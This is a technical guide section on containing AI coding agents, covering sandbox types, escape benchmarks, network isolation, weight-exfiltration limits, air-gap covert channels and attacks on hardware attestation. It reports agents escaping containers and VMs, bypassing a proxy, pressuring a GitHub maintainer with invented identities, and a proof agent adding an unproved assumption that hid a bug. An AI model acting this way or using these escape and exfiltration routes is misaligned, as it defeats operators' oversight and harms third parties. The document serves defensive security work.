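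## Choosing a software sandbox and deciding how long to trust it

Quick patching removes reported flaws, but the coding agent may find an unreported one. The less of the host machine's code the agent can reach, the fewer such flaws there are likely to be. The four main kinds of sandbox differ greatly in how much of that code they expose.

### What each kind shares with the host

A container shares the most with its host. It is a group of programs that the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, keeps apart from everything else on the machine. The agent's code calls that kernel directly whenever it opens a file or sends data. An operator can block some of these calls, but Agache, Brooker and colleagues point out in *Firecracker* (2020) that this breaks software that needs them. A trivial program needs 15 different calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needed 224. A coding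 agent that builds and tests other people's software probably needs many.

An ordinary virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel must still find a flaw in the software that runs the VM to get out. On Linux, that software is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, together with QEMU, a program that imitates devices such as disks, screens and network cards. Agache and colleagues counted 120,000 lines of code in KVM and more than 1.4 million in QEMU, which its developers built to be flexible and full-featured.

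Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for its own cloud services, keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of code. It left out USB, sound, video, old hardware and the ability to move a running VM to another machine. It starts in under an eighth of a second, fast enough to use a new VM for every job. Amazon wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors but not all of them. *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in an unnamed VM product written in a memory-safe way. Later versions of Firecracker also added support for PCI, a standard way of attaching devices, which the 2020 design lacked. In April 2026, NIST's flaw database listed a flaw in the PCI code that could, under some conditions, let a program in the VM run code on the host.

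A formally verified kernel has a mathematical proof that its code does what its designers specified. The best known is seL4, which has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026), compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. It has no file system, network software or device drivers, so a coding agent would need Linux in a VM on top of it. Each VM has its own monitor (the equivalent of QEMU), which runs as an unprivileged program. An agent that broke into its monitor would gain only the monitor's existing access.

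| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Approximate code at the boundary | Conveniences that add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole host kernel | Up to tens of millions of lines, less whatever the operator blocks | Extra privileges, host folders, access to the container manager |
| Ordinary VM | KVM, virtual devices and the kernel services behind them | 1.5 million lines, plus those services | Display, sound, USB, file sharing, networking |
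| Minimal VM (Firecracker) | KVM, a few virtual devices and the kernel services behind them | 170,000 lines, plus those services | PCI support, extra devices |
| VM on seL4 | The verified kernel and the hardware | 10,000–12,000 lines, plus any shared drivers | Reused Linux drivers, devices that write directly to memory |

Line counts are a crude measure, because an agent can reach only some of the code and some parts have been tested much more than others. The figures for VMs also date from 2020.

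### What escape tests have found

AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tests of whether an agent can escape a container, in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) found that leading models often escaped from badly configured containers but never passed the hardest tests. It also found that within two months Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in every test.

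Part of that improvement came from a larger budget, since the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt and the older ones only 2.5 million. The testers also planted a known weakness in every container, so the results are weak evidence about containers with up-to-date software and no configuration mistakes. But AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says that such mistakes easily arise in developer tools and hurried prototypes, and AISI's own test containers had some. During development, models found four ways out that the designers hadn't intended. Many of the early attempts cost about $1 each.

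Newer models weren't always better at escaping. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and its successor, GPT-5.2, in 27%. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using its full budget in 92% of its failed attempts, so its lower escape rate may reflect stopping early rather than weaker ability.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes August 2026 tests in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary VM three times, even after updates, but did not escape Firecracker in the time it had.

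This was one researcher's test on one machine, and some conditions favoured the agent. The researcher ran the agent from outside the VM, so a crash didn't end its work, and restarted the computer whenever it froze. The machine used an older version of Linux that receives some fixes late. The first "escape" froze the host before the agent had read its target file. The third escape is harder to dismiss because the researcher had by then rebuilt the VM software from its newest source code and removed unneeded features.

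The agent froze the host in the Firecracker test too, using kernel flaws that already had fixes, and the researcher thinks it might have escaped with more time. The test still supports choosing a minimal VM over an ordinary one, but it doesn't show how much longer the minimal VM will last.

### A simple model of a sandbox's lifetime

Suppose an agent that is trying to escape needs on average T hours to find a way out, and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. Its chance of escaping within t hours is then

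1 − e^(−t/T).

If T is 1,000, one 10-hour job carries a 1% risk of escape, and a hundred such jobs carry a 63% risk. If T is 100, the risk is 9.5% for one job and almost 100% for a hundred. These values of T are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

A firm can also calculate the T it needs from the risk it will accept. If the coding agent runs for 100 hours a month and the firm accepts a 5% chance of escape over a year, T has to be at least 23,400 hours. A sandbox with a T of 4 hours would survive a 12-hour attack about one time in twenty, so surviving such an attack is good evidence only that T is above 4 hours. Showing to the same standard that T is above 23,400 hours would take about 70,000 hours of failed attacks, which is more than any ordinary trial could provide.

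T also falls as models improve. Let B be the number of agent hours that would use up the acceptable risk at today's T. If the agent runs for h hours a month and T halves every D months, the risk runs out after

D × log₂(1 + 0.693 × B / (h × D)) months.

Suppose T is 100,000 hours today, again for illustration, and the firm accepts a 5% risk over the whole time it uses the sandbox. B is then about 5,130 hours. At 100 hours a month, the sandbox would last 51 months if models stopped improving. It would last 15 months if T halved every 4.7 months, the doubling time AISI estimated in February for the length of hacking tasks models can complete. It would last 7 months if T halved every 1.5 months, close to AISI's fastest estimate.

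These lifetimes are based on a guess that T halves whenever the length of those tasks doubles. They are calculated for a firm that always runs the newest model, and they leave out patches, which increase T.

### Why the rate of escape isn't constant

Splitting work into short runs probably reduces the risk of escape in practice, although in this model a hundred 10-hour jobs carry the same risk as one 1,000-hour job. Escaping can take a long stretch of connected work. Trail of Bits' agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoning several approaches before it combined several flaws. If an escape needs at least 12 hours of accumulated work, an agent that starts from nothing every 10 hours will never escape.

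But a new run can start with notes from an earlier one. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes coding agents that wrote their progress into the project's files so that a new agent could continue the task. They were instructed to do this to help with long jobs, but an agent trying to escape the sandbox could do it too. A new VM is therefore of limited use if the agent's notes survive in the code folder. The firm should carry over only the changes it has approved and delete everything else.

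The rate can also fall during a run. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount, and each extra token added less than the one before. We would expect this pattern if agents find the easy weaknesses early. The longer a sandbox has held against a given model, the more likely it is that the model can't break it.

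A newly published flaw can suddenly reduce T. With small budgets, two models escaped a container much sooner when Marchand and colleagues told them which weakness it had. A public description of a flaw could help an agent in the same way. The firm should discard its estimate of T whenever someone publishes a serious flaw in the sandbox or the firm changes the agent's model.

### Setting up the sandbox

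For most firms, the sensible choice today is a new minimal VM for each job, on a host that gets security fixes quickly. Removing features from the VM takes little effort and can stop an attacker from exploiting real flaws. Trail of Bits' agent found a flaw in QEMU that it couldn't exploit because the VM had no display attached.

Fast updates matter just as much with a minimal VM, because it still depends on the host's kernel. The Hacker News (2026) reported in October on a critical Linux flaw that let code inside a VM read the host's memory. A buyer of a hosted sandbox should ask how soon the provider patches both the host's kernel and the sandbox.

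A second boundary helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent boundaries each have a 1% chance of failing during a job, both will fail in about 1 in 10,000 jobs. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a VM as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Firecracker comes with an outer layer called the jailer, which should confine an agent that gets out of the VM. But AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the jailer too, and because both layers rely on the host's kernel, one kernel flaw could defeat both. Running the agent on a separate physical machine with nothing valuable on it adds a more independent boundary.

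Sandbox crashes can be an early warning. In the longer SandboxEscapeBench runs, the sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts and in roughly half to two-thirds of failed attempts by the other new models. Many hosting systems restart a crashed VM automatically and keep no record of what happened inside it. The software firm should save a copy of the VM before it restarts and find out what the agent was doing.

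### What a formal proof covers

Unlike testing, a formal proof covers every situation a program might face, and a computer checks each step. Heiser describes three linked proofs for seL4. The first shows that the source code meets its specification, the second that the compiled program matches the source code, and the third that the specification enforces isolation, so that one program can't read or change another's data without permission. If these proofs are correct, the flaws they rule out don't exist, so even a far more capable model would have to attack something the proofs assume.

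seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proofs assume are correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described and that no device misuses direct access to memory. They don't cover secrets that leak through timing. As of March 2026 they applied only to a single processor core, according to Heiser, so they wouldn't cover a firm that runs its builds on 16 cores. The confidentiality proof for common 64-bit Arm chips was also unfinished at that point.

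seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. That is an impressive record, but a hardware fault or a bad configuration wouldn't count as a violation. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 doesn't give anyone a verified system. If the software firm grants the agent's VM access to its key store, a perfect kernel will correctly allow the agent to read the secret key.

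Renting verified isolation is easier than building on seL4. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that Amazon made available in June 2026 on cloud servers with its Graviton5 processors. The rest of Amazon's VM software has to go through this component to reach any customer's data, so an agent that broke into the unverified part still shouldn't be able to read another VM. Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025) puts the component's formal models and proofs at about 260,000 lines. They assume that the compiler and the hardware are correct, and Saidi says they cover the operations that start, run and shut down a VM but not yet every major component. They also cover only the isolation between VMs, so if the firm puts its agent and its key store in two containers on one rented VM, the proof doesn't apply to the separation between those containers.

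### Whether AI is making proofs cheaper

The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, not counting reusable tools. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost at $350 a line and notes that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification quadruples the work. At that price, hardly anyone could justify verifying a sandbox.

AI was of limited help with software verification at the start of 2026. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a smaller set. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed that two general-purpose reasoning models failed to prove a representative seL4 theorem. By July, a coding agent was completing expert-level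 proofs in full when allowed up to 30 retries with feedback from a proof checker, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, at MIT, then used agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days and cost under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented servers and the researchers' own time. If both worked full-time, they spent less than seven person-months, about a twentieth of the effort for seL4. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar saving, roughly 20- to 40-fold, on other security software.

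The xv6 proof covers several processor cores, the start-up code and the machine-level code, which seL4's proofs leave out. It also covers a simple sandbox, in which an untrusted program can change only files passed to it already open. But it doesn't show that the system will keep running, or that one program can't spy on another, which seL4's confidentiality proof does show.

Easier proof maintenance may matter more to buyers than an easier first proof. Any change to a verified kernel can invalidate its proof, and this used to be a reason to change the kernel rarely. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated xv6, agents repaired the proof in a median of 35 minutes, and the slowest measured repair took 12.2 hours. A vendor working at that speed could issue urgent fixes without giving up the proof.

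Agents still need supervision. One couldn't prove part of xv6 correct, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug it hadn't noticed. In another case, a theorem about surviving power failures was worthless because it assumed the disk returned to its original state at every restart. The agents' notes mentioned this, but the researchers hadn't read that far. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a program that passed every proof despite a mistake in how it derived its encryption keys. The xv6 proof also depends on the official model of the processor, which contained an error.

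A buyer offered a "verified" sandbox should therefore ask for the exact statement proved, the list of assumptions, and the name of someone independent who has read both. Reading both is manageable. The xv6 development has 1.6 million lines, but its file system theorem depends on about 4,000 lines of definitions, plus some 21,000 for the processor model.

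## Network isolation

Even a perfect sandbox can't stop the coding agent from misusing a connection the firm has allowed. If the network allows it, the agent can send the secret key to a stranger without breaking out of its VM. If it does break out, the network determines which machines it can attack next.

### From filtered access to physical separation

The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest.

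| Option | What enforces it | What a capable model could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered internet access | Software that recognises bad sites or traffic | Anything the filter misjudges, and the filter itself |
| Approved destinations only | A firewall or gateway with a list | The gateway, mistakes in the list, the approved services |
| Segmented internal network | Routers, switches and login systems | Wrong settings, and accounts or tools that several segments share |
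| One-way link | The hardware of the link | The software that receives the data, and any forgotten second connection |
| Physical separation | Walls and staff procedures | Files that people carry across, the people themselves, nearby devices |

A filter has to detect harmful activity, which can take place on reputable sites. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 hacking test in which agents had open internet access to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site that many programmers use every day. A filter that allowed GitHub might well have allowed this too. AISI doesn't count the incident as an escape, because it had given the agents internet access. It now requires a reason for granting that access.

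Limiting an agent to a list of approved destinations leaves it much less to attack, but an agent that exploits a flaw in an approved service could reach everything that service can.

Segmentation divides an internal network into segments so that a machine can connect only to others in its own segment. A segment may have no route to the internet. But segments often share a login system or a set of administration tools, and an attacker who takes over either may not need to defeat the routers to reach other segments.

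A one-way link has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software flaw can reverse it. An inward link would let the coding agent receive packages but not send out the secret key. An outward link could carry logs to a safe machine, but could also carry the key. Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests one-way cables for data centres that hold model weights, but expresses uncertainty about how practical they would be.

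### Why "no internet access" is rarely the whole truth

The software firm's agent has an indirect connection to the internet even if the firewall lets it connect only to the package server, a setup the firm might describe as having no internet access. The server fetches new packages from the internet, and the agent's requests partly determine which ones. A flaw in the server could also give the agent the server's own access, as OpenAI found in July. The firm can remove the server's live internet connection by stocking it with a fixed set of packages and having staff update them by a separate route.

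Caches, which store files for reuse, create a similar path. If several machines share a cache of build results, an agent with no outside connection can leave a file there for a machine that is connected. The firm could let the agent read the shared cache but write only to its own separate cache.

Most coding agents also have an outside connection to the model itself. They send what they read to the model developer's servers, so any secret they open may leave the firm during normal work.

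In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reported what an agent learned with little more than this connection. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox where its only outside access at first was through internal proxies that passed its requests to language models. AISI then told the agent to find out how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name, and worked out the cloud provider and part of the internal architecture. One request to the model interface returned the names of more than a thousand customised models, from which the agent reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

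AISI hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Once, it bypassed a new proxy and connected directly to outside services. The agent was following instructions to explore, and AISI doesn't report that it attacked anything. But names and network details are useful to an attacker, and an agent could include them in a request to an outside service. An agent can also use them to infer that it is in a test. Removing every clue may not prevent this, since an unusually empty environment is also a clue, as AISI points out.

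Cloud services add paths that are harder to see, because much of the isolation between users consists of permission settings. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July, describes attacks by several models on a copy of AISI's research platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model combined five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed that route. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the model's activity, although a more advanced one flagged some.

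The software firm could run the same kind of search on its own network. All the model use in AISI's two-week project cost under £1,000, though experienced engineers also had to separate real problems from false reports.

### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, provides the best public evidence on how well segmentation works against current models. AISI gave the corporate, management and research parts of the network separate systems of accounts and permissions. The tested models started with a network connection but no login, and had to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part. AISI did not plant a route for them to find.

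In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The models had advantages beyond having their safeguards off and facing no active defenders. Help Net Security reports that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked poorly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked fixes issued since September. The mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

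The results show that separate accounts, encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators may not contain a model that can reach the machines behind the router. They are much weaker evidence about the router, because the mistake let the models bypass it. AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version and to start models both outside and inside the network.

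Until those results are available, a buyer should treat segmentation as a way to delay an attack long enough for people to respond. A median of 15.4 hours would give an alert security team a fair chance to do so. But Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that began at midnight could finish before the office opened.

The test provides no evidence about physical separation, because the models worked inside one connected network without internet access and their task did not require them to leave it.

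Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, though he cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027. His advice in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* includes removing internet access from every system that doesn't need it.

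### What an egress limit protects

An egress limit caps how much data can leave per second, so the time needed to steal something is its size divided by that rate. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, one terabyte of model weights (8 trillion bits) takes about 93 days to steal, while a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.256 milliseconds. The limit therefore protects bulk data but not small secrets. It would also do little to protect the software firm's code, since 100 megabytes could be copied out in 13 minutes.

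The limit is unusual because it caps how much of a model's weights can be stolen over the network, whatever the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network. A more capable attacker can't get more through unless it defeats whatever enforces the limit. Redwood Research therefore recommends cables that physically can't carry data faster than the limit, along with several independent devices that count the data sent.

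A thief can still shorten the 93 days by compressing the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) reports that weights can shrink by a factor of 16 to 100 if the thief is willing to retrain the model afterwards. That would cut the 93 days to between 22 hours and 6 days. The evidence is stronger for the lower ratio. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test after roughly 16-fold compression and retraining, compared with 56.5% before. A model with 7 billion parameters, which received much less retraining, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after roughly tenfold compression. The highest ratios are based on how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals, not on tests of a working model. Developers also often store weights in a compressed form already, so a thief would gain less by compressing them further.

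The other difficulty is that customers need the same connection. A connection limited to one megabit per second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, so the connection could serve about 360,000 users. If each user also received one image a day, it could serve only about 7,000.

The largest services need much higher upload limits. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day. A limit high enough for that traffic would also allow a one-terabyte model to be copied out in a day. Compressing the text losslessly would allow a stricter limit and extend the time to 5–10 days. In a more extreme method, a small model outside the network sends yes-or-no questions to a large model inside, which answers each with a single bit. That could extend the time to 250 days,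 but it doesn't yet work reliably.

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which people would probably notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing messages out only in reply to incoming requests. A thief who controls the server would then have to hide data inside ordinary answers.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, look for such hidden data by rerunning the same prompts on a trusted server and comparing the answers. The answers sometimes differ even when no data is hidden in them, so the method adds up small amounts of evidence over many answers. It detected a relatively crude attack in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. On one model, it failed to detect a stealthier attack, which leaked about 0.03 bits per token,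 within the trial's 250 answers.

At that r, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens. OpenAI produces an estimated terabyte of text a day, so it would need well over a year to produce that many tokens, or about a month if the thief had compressed the weights 16-fold. Sending a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers as long as those in the trial.

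Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it treats unusual outgoing traffic as a possible theft. An earlier Redwood Research analysis estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to defeat a data centre's physical security instead of stealing over the network, and about a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

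### Physical separation and its cost

Physical separation, or an air gap, would remove most of the coding agent's usefulness. The best closed models run on their developers' servers, so the firm would have to buy its own processors and use an open-weight model, which is likely to be several months behind. Staff would have to carry every package in and every finished change out by hand. They would also have to carry in security fixes, which Haigh advises installing within hours. An air gap makes more sense for a stored copy of model weights, or for testing a dangerous model, than for everyday programming.

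People who carry things across the gap can also carry an attack. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) lists portable media, compromised suppliers and tampered hardware as ways in, and cites Stuxnet, the 2010 attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges. At the software firm, staff would carry the agent's work out deliberately. If the agent hid malicious code in a finished change, that code would run on connected machines as soon as the firm released it. An air gap can't prevent that, so the firm would still depend on the people or tools that review the code.

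A capable model might also persuade someone to help it. In AISI's July incident, the agent invented several identities to pressure the GitHub project's maintainer into accepting its code. The maintainer refused, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance. Redwood Research suggests searching everyone who leaves the data centre and having staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Searches make it harder to smuggle out a storage device, but an employee could still memorise a short password.

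### Covert channels

Data can also cross an air gap without anyone carrying it. In a covert channel, software on the isolated computer changes something physical, such as a light, a sound or a radio emission, and a nearby device detects the change. *LED-it-GO* (2017) reached 4,000 bits per second by blinking a computer's hard-drive light. *RAMBO* (2024) sent hundreds of bits per second using radio signals from a computer's memory. The table compares these rates with the egress limit, using 500 bits per second for *RAMBO*.

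| Route | 256-bit key | 100 MB of code | 1 TB of weights | The same weights compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network limited to 1 megabit per second | 0.3 milliseconds | 13 minutes | 93 days | 6 days |
| Hard-drive light | 0.06 seconds | 2.3 days | 63 years | 4 years |
| Radio signals from memory | 0.5 seconds | 19 days | about 500 years | 32 years |

These channels work only over short distances. *VisiSploit* (2016) summarises the ranges as about 5–10 metres for electromagnetic channels and 15 metres for sound, while light needs a clear line of sight. Shielding doesn't block every channel. *ODINI* (2018) used magnetic fields to get data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The receiver can be an everyday object, such as the smartphone in *SPECTER* (2026), which was connected to the isolated computer by USB and received data as its charging switched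 on and off.

Each of these channels needs hostile software on the isolated machine and a nearby receiver. A contained model might write the software, but it can't put a receiver in the room, so it would need a human accomplice or a device that someone had already compromised. The main threat is therefore a thief with inside help. Human researchers achieved the published rates, and a capable model might find faster methods, but distance and background noise would still limit them.

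Commands can also travel inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* showed that some devices with no radio can receive radio commands once an attacker's code is running on them, and that defences designed to stop data from leaving don't address this. An outsider might be able to send instructions this way to an agent behind an air gap.

Operators could block many of these channels cheaply by keeping phones and smartwatches out of the room, covering indicator lights and leaving several metres of controlled space around the machines. These measures matter more when the air gap protects encryption keys than when it protects only weights, because a key can cross the gap in under a second.

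## Hardware attestation

A key can leave even a tightly restricted network in under a second, so the software firm also needs to control which machines receive one. The firm may have moved the secret key out of the agent's reach and into a gateway, a program that adds the key to approved requests. But whoever controls the gateway's computer can usually replace the program or read the key from memory. Hardware attestation lets the firm's key store check what software that computer has loaded before sending it the key.

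### From a key in the chip to a released secret

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how attestation works on AMD's server processors. At the software firm, it would take five steps:

1. Each chip contains a unique secret, the root seed. A small security processor on the chip derives a signing key from it, and AMD issues a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine AMD chip.
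2. When the gateway's VM starts, the security processor measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the measured software changes.
3. The VM asks for a report. The security processor combines the measurement, the VM's settings and the versions of the chip's own firmware (its built-in software), and signs the result.
4. The firm's key store checks the signature against AMD's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the approved gateway.
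5. If everything matches, the key store sends the secret key.

The processor also encrypts the VM's memory, so the host shouldn't be able to read the key after it arrives. A VM with this protection is called a confidential VM. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Intel's reports have room for 64 bytes chosen by the VM. The key store can send a random number and require the report to include it there, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

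AMD's signing key changes with the firmware version. The chip hashes the root seed repeatedly, and newer firmware receives the result of fewer rounds. In a simplified example, version 10 gets the seed after 245 rounds and version 11 after 244. Version 11 can compute version 10's key by hashing once more, but version 10 can't compute version 11's because the hash can't be reversed. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign reports as new firmware, and the key store can refuse any machine that lacks a security fix.

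### Extending the check to the GPU

Large AI models run mainly on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel's and Nvidia's protections work together. The GPU starts in a protected mode, and the system encrypts its links to the main processor and to other GPUs. A remote party then checks one report from the Intel chip and one from the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only if both checks succeed.

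Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, found that this protection slowed well-configured models by only about 1–3%, which is less than people used to expect. Unadjusted software slowed by 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%. They did not test security. The weights pass through the confidential VM on their way to the GPU, so an attacker who can read the VM's memory could presumably copy them there.

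### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws or that a model will behave well. If the measurement covers the weights, the report can confirm that nobody has swapped them, but a model that would leak the secret key also has a valid measurement.

The report can also be out of date. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that AMD measures a VM only at launch, while Intel can also record components loaded later. If an agent altered the gateway an hour after it started, a new AMD report would still describe the original. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026), a review by Google staff with Intel's help, describes a different gap in Intel's reports. When a cloud provider updates the chip's low-level code on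 a running machine, reports don't reflect the change until another component restarts, and nothing tells the VM to request a new report.

A TEE protects the software inside it from the host, but containment requires protection in the other direction. Intel assumes that the host may be malicious but doesn't promise to keep a VM running, because the host can always deny it resources. This helps containment because an operator can still shut down an agent running inside a TEE.

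However, the operator would have trouble seeing what the agent was doing. Memory encryption blocks monitors that read the VM's memory from the host, and Nvidia's main performance-analysis tool disables its GPU tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking data. An agent in a TEE still needs a sandbox and a monitor, and putting the monitor in the same VM gives the agent a chance to tamper with it.

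It makes more sense to use the TEE for components the agent mustn't touch, such as the gateway and the key store. TEEs are supposed to protect their contents from a rogue host, which is the threat if the agent escapes its sandbox and takes over the host. *Airlock* similarly proposes moving the agent's supervisor into a separate protected VM.

### Attacks from October 2025 to November 2026

Researchers reported the seven attacks below on AMD's and Intel's TEEs to the manufacturers before publishing them. "Control of the host" means control of the hypervisor (the software that runs the machine's VMs) or equivalent privileges.

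| Attack | Published | Access required | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access to the server's memory | None planned by AMD |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host, with hyperthreading switched on | Yes, from mid-2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the host | Yes, for servers from November 2025 |
| EPYC Milan root-seed extraction | 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | Uncertain: part of the flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture |
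| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the host | Partial: an optional Intel setting blocks some effects but not forged reports |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the host and its start-up software, plus an add-in card such as a GPU | Some firmware released in August, the rest planned for December |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the host | Some updates released in August, the rest planned for November |

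Only TEE.fail and DDRop need physical access. The other five, which all broke AMD's protection, need only software control of the host, assuming the host already has the add-in card that Mior needs, as most servers that run AI models would.

The proportion of attacks that need only software depends on which attacks we count. *RMPocalypse* (2025), *BreakFAST* (2026) and *Staleus* (2026) also broke AMD's protection through software, while Battering RAM, disclosed in October 2025, needed a device inside the machine. If we include these four, eight of the eleven attacks need only software.

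A model can't open a server and install a device, so the physical attacks require a human accomplice. They are quite practical for a thief with such an accomplice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built the device in *DDRop* from $159 of parts and say someone could install it in minutes. They list technicians, suppliers and governments with legal powers among those who might get the necessary access.

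The software attacks matter more for containing a model, and some are very reliable. Mior's main test succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Theobald (2026) reports in *StackWarp* that the attack allows a complete takeover of a confidential VM.

Five of the seven attacks (all but StackWarp and Skyfall) can also forge attestation reports on at least some chips. The firm's key store might then receive a valid signature and the right measurement from a machine running altered software, and send that machine the secret key. A firm that relies on attestation may not notice, because the forged report passes the check that should warn it.

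Intel's TDX has had software flaws too, so its absence from the list of software attacks doesn't show that it is safer. Swidowski and colleagues found one flaw that would let a malicious host take over a confidential VM completely. Four more would let a malicious host or VM leak memory from the Intel software that protects all the VMs on the machine. An agent running inside a confidential VM might have been able to use those four without taking over the host first. Intel has fixed all five. The first did not affect Google's customers, because Google had never switched on the feature that contained it, and Google found no sign that anyone had used the other four against them.

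### When the report is genuine but the connection isn't

In July 2026, several suppliers acknowledged a flaw that can defeat attestation even when the chip works correctly. Some products send the attestation report while setting up an encrypted connection. The report proves that a genuine TEE exists somewhere, but these products don't tie it securely to the connection. The key store could therefore check a genuine report from the gateway and then send the secret key to a different machine.

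Willems, Brighindi and colleagues (2026) say in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that such systems can fail even without physical access. Google Cloud Community's *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link* describes a formal analysis that found the flaw in every production system of this type.

The response was much faster than for the chip flaws. The IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) lists the first acknowledgements on 9 and 10 July. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable code on 22 July, and a proposed standard was withdrawn by its authors the next day. Standards work is now moving towards sending the report after the connection is established. The software firm should ask its supplier when the report arrives and what ties it to the connection.

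### Whether attestation declines slowly

Hardware controls may lose effectiveness against the software attacks more quickly than is commonly believed. These attacks exploit mistakes in firmware and chip design, and finding such mistakes depends partly on flaw-finding skills that have improved quickly in other areas. The common view that hardware controls weaken slowly as models improve is plausible for physical barriers, which a model cannot physically tamper with, although a better model may be better at persuading someone to help. It is also plausible for the signatures, if their owners handle the keys well.

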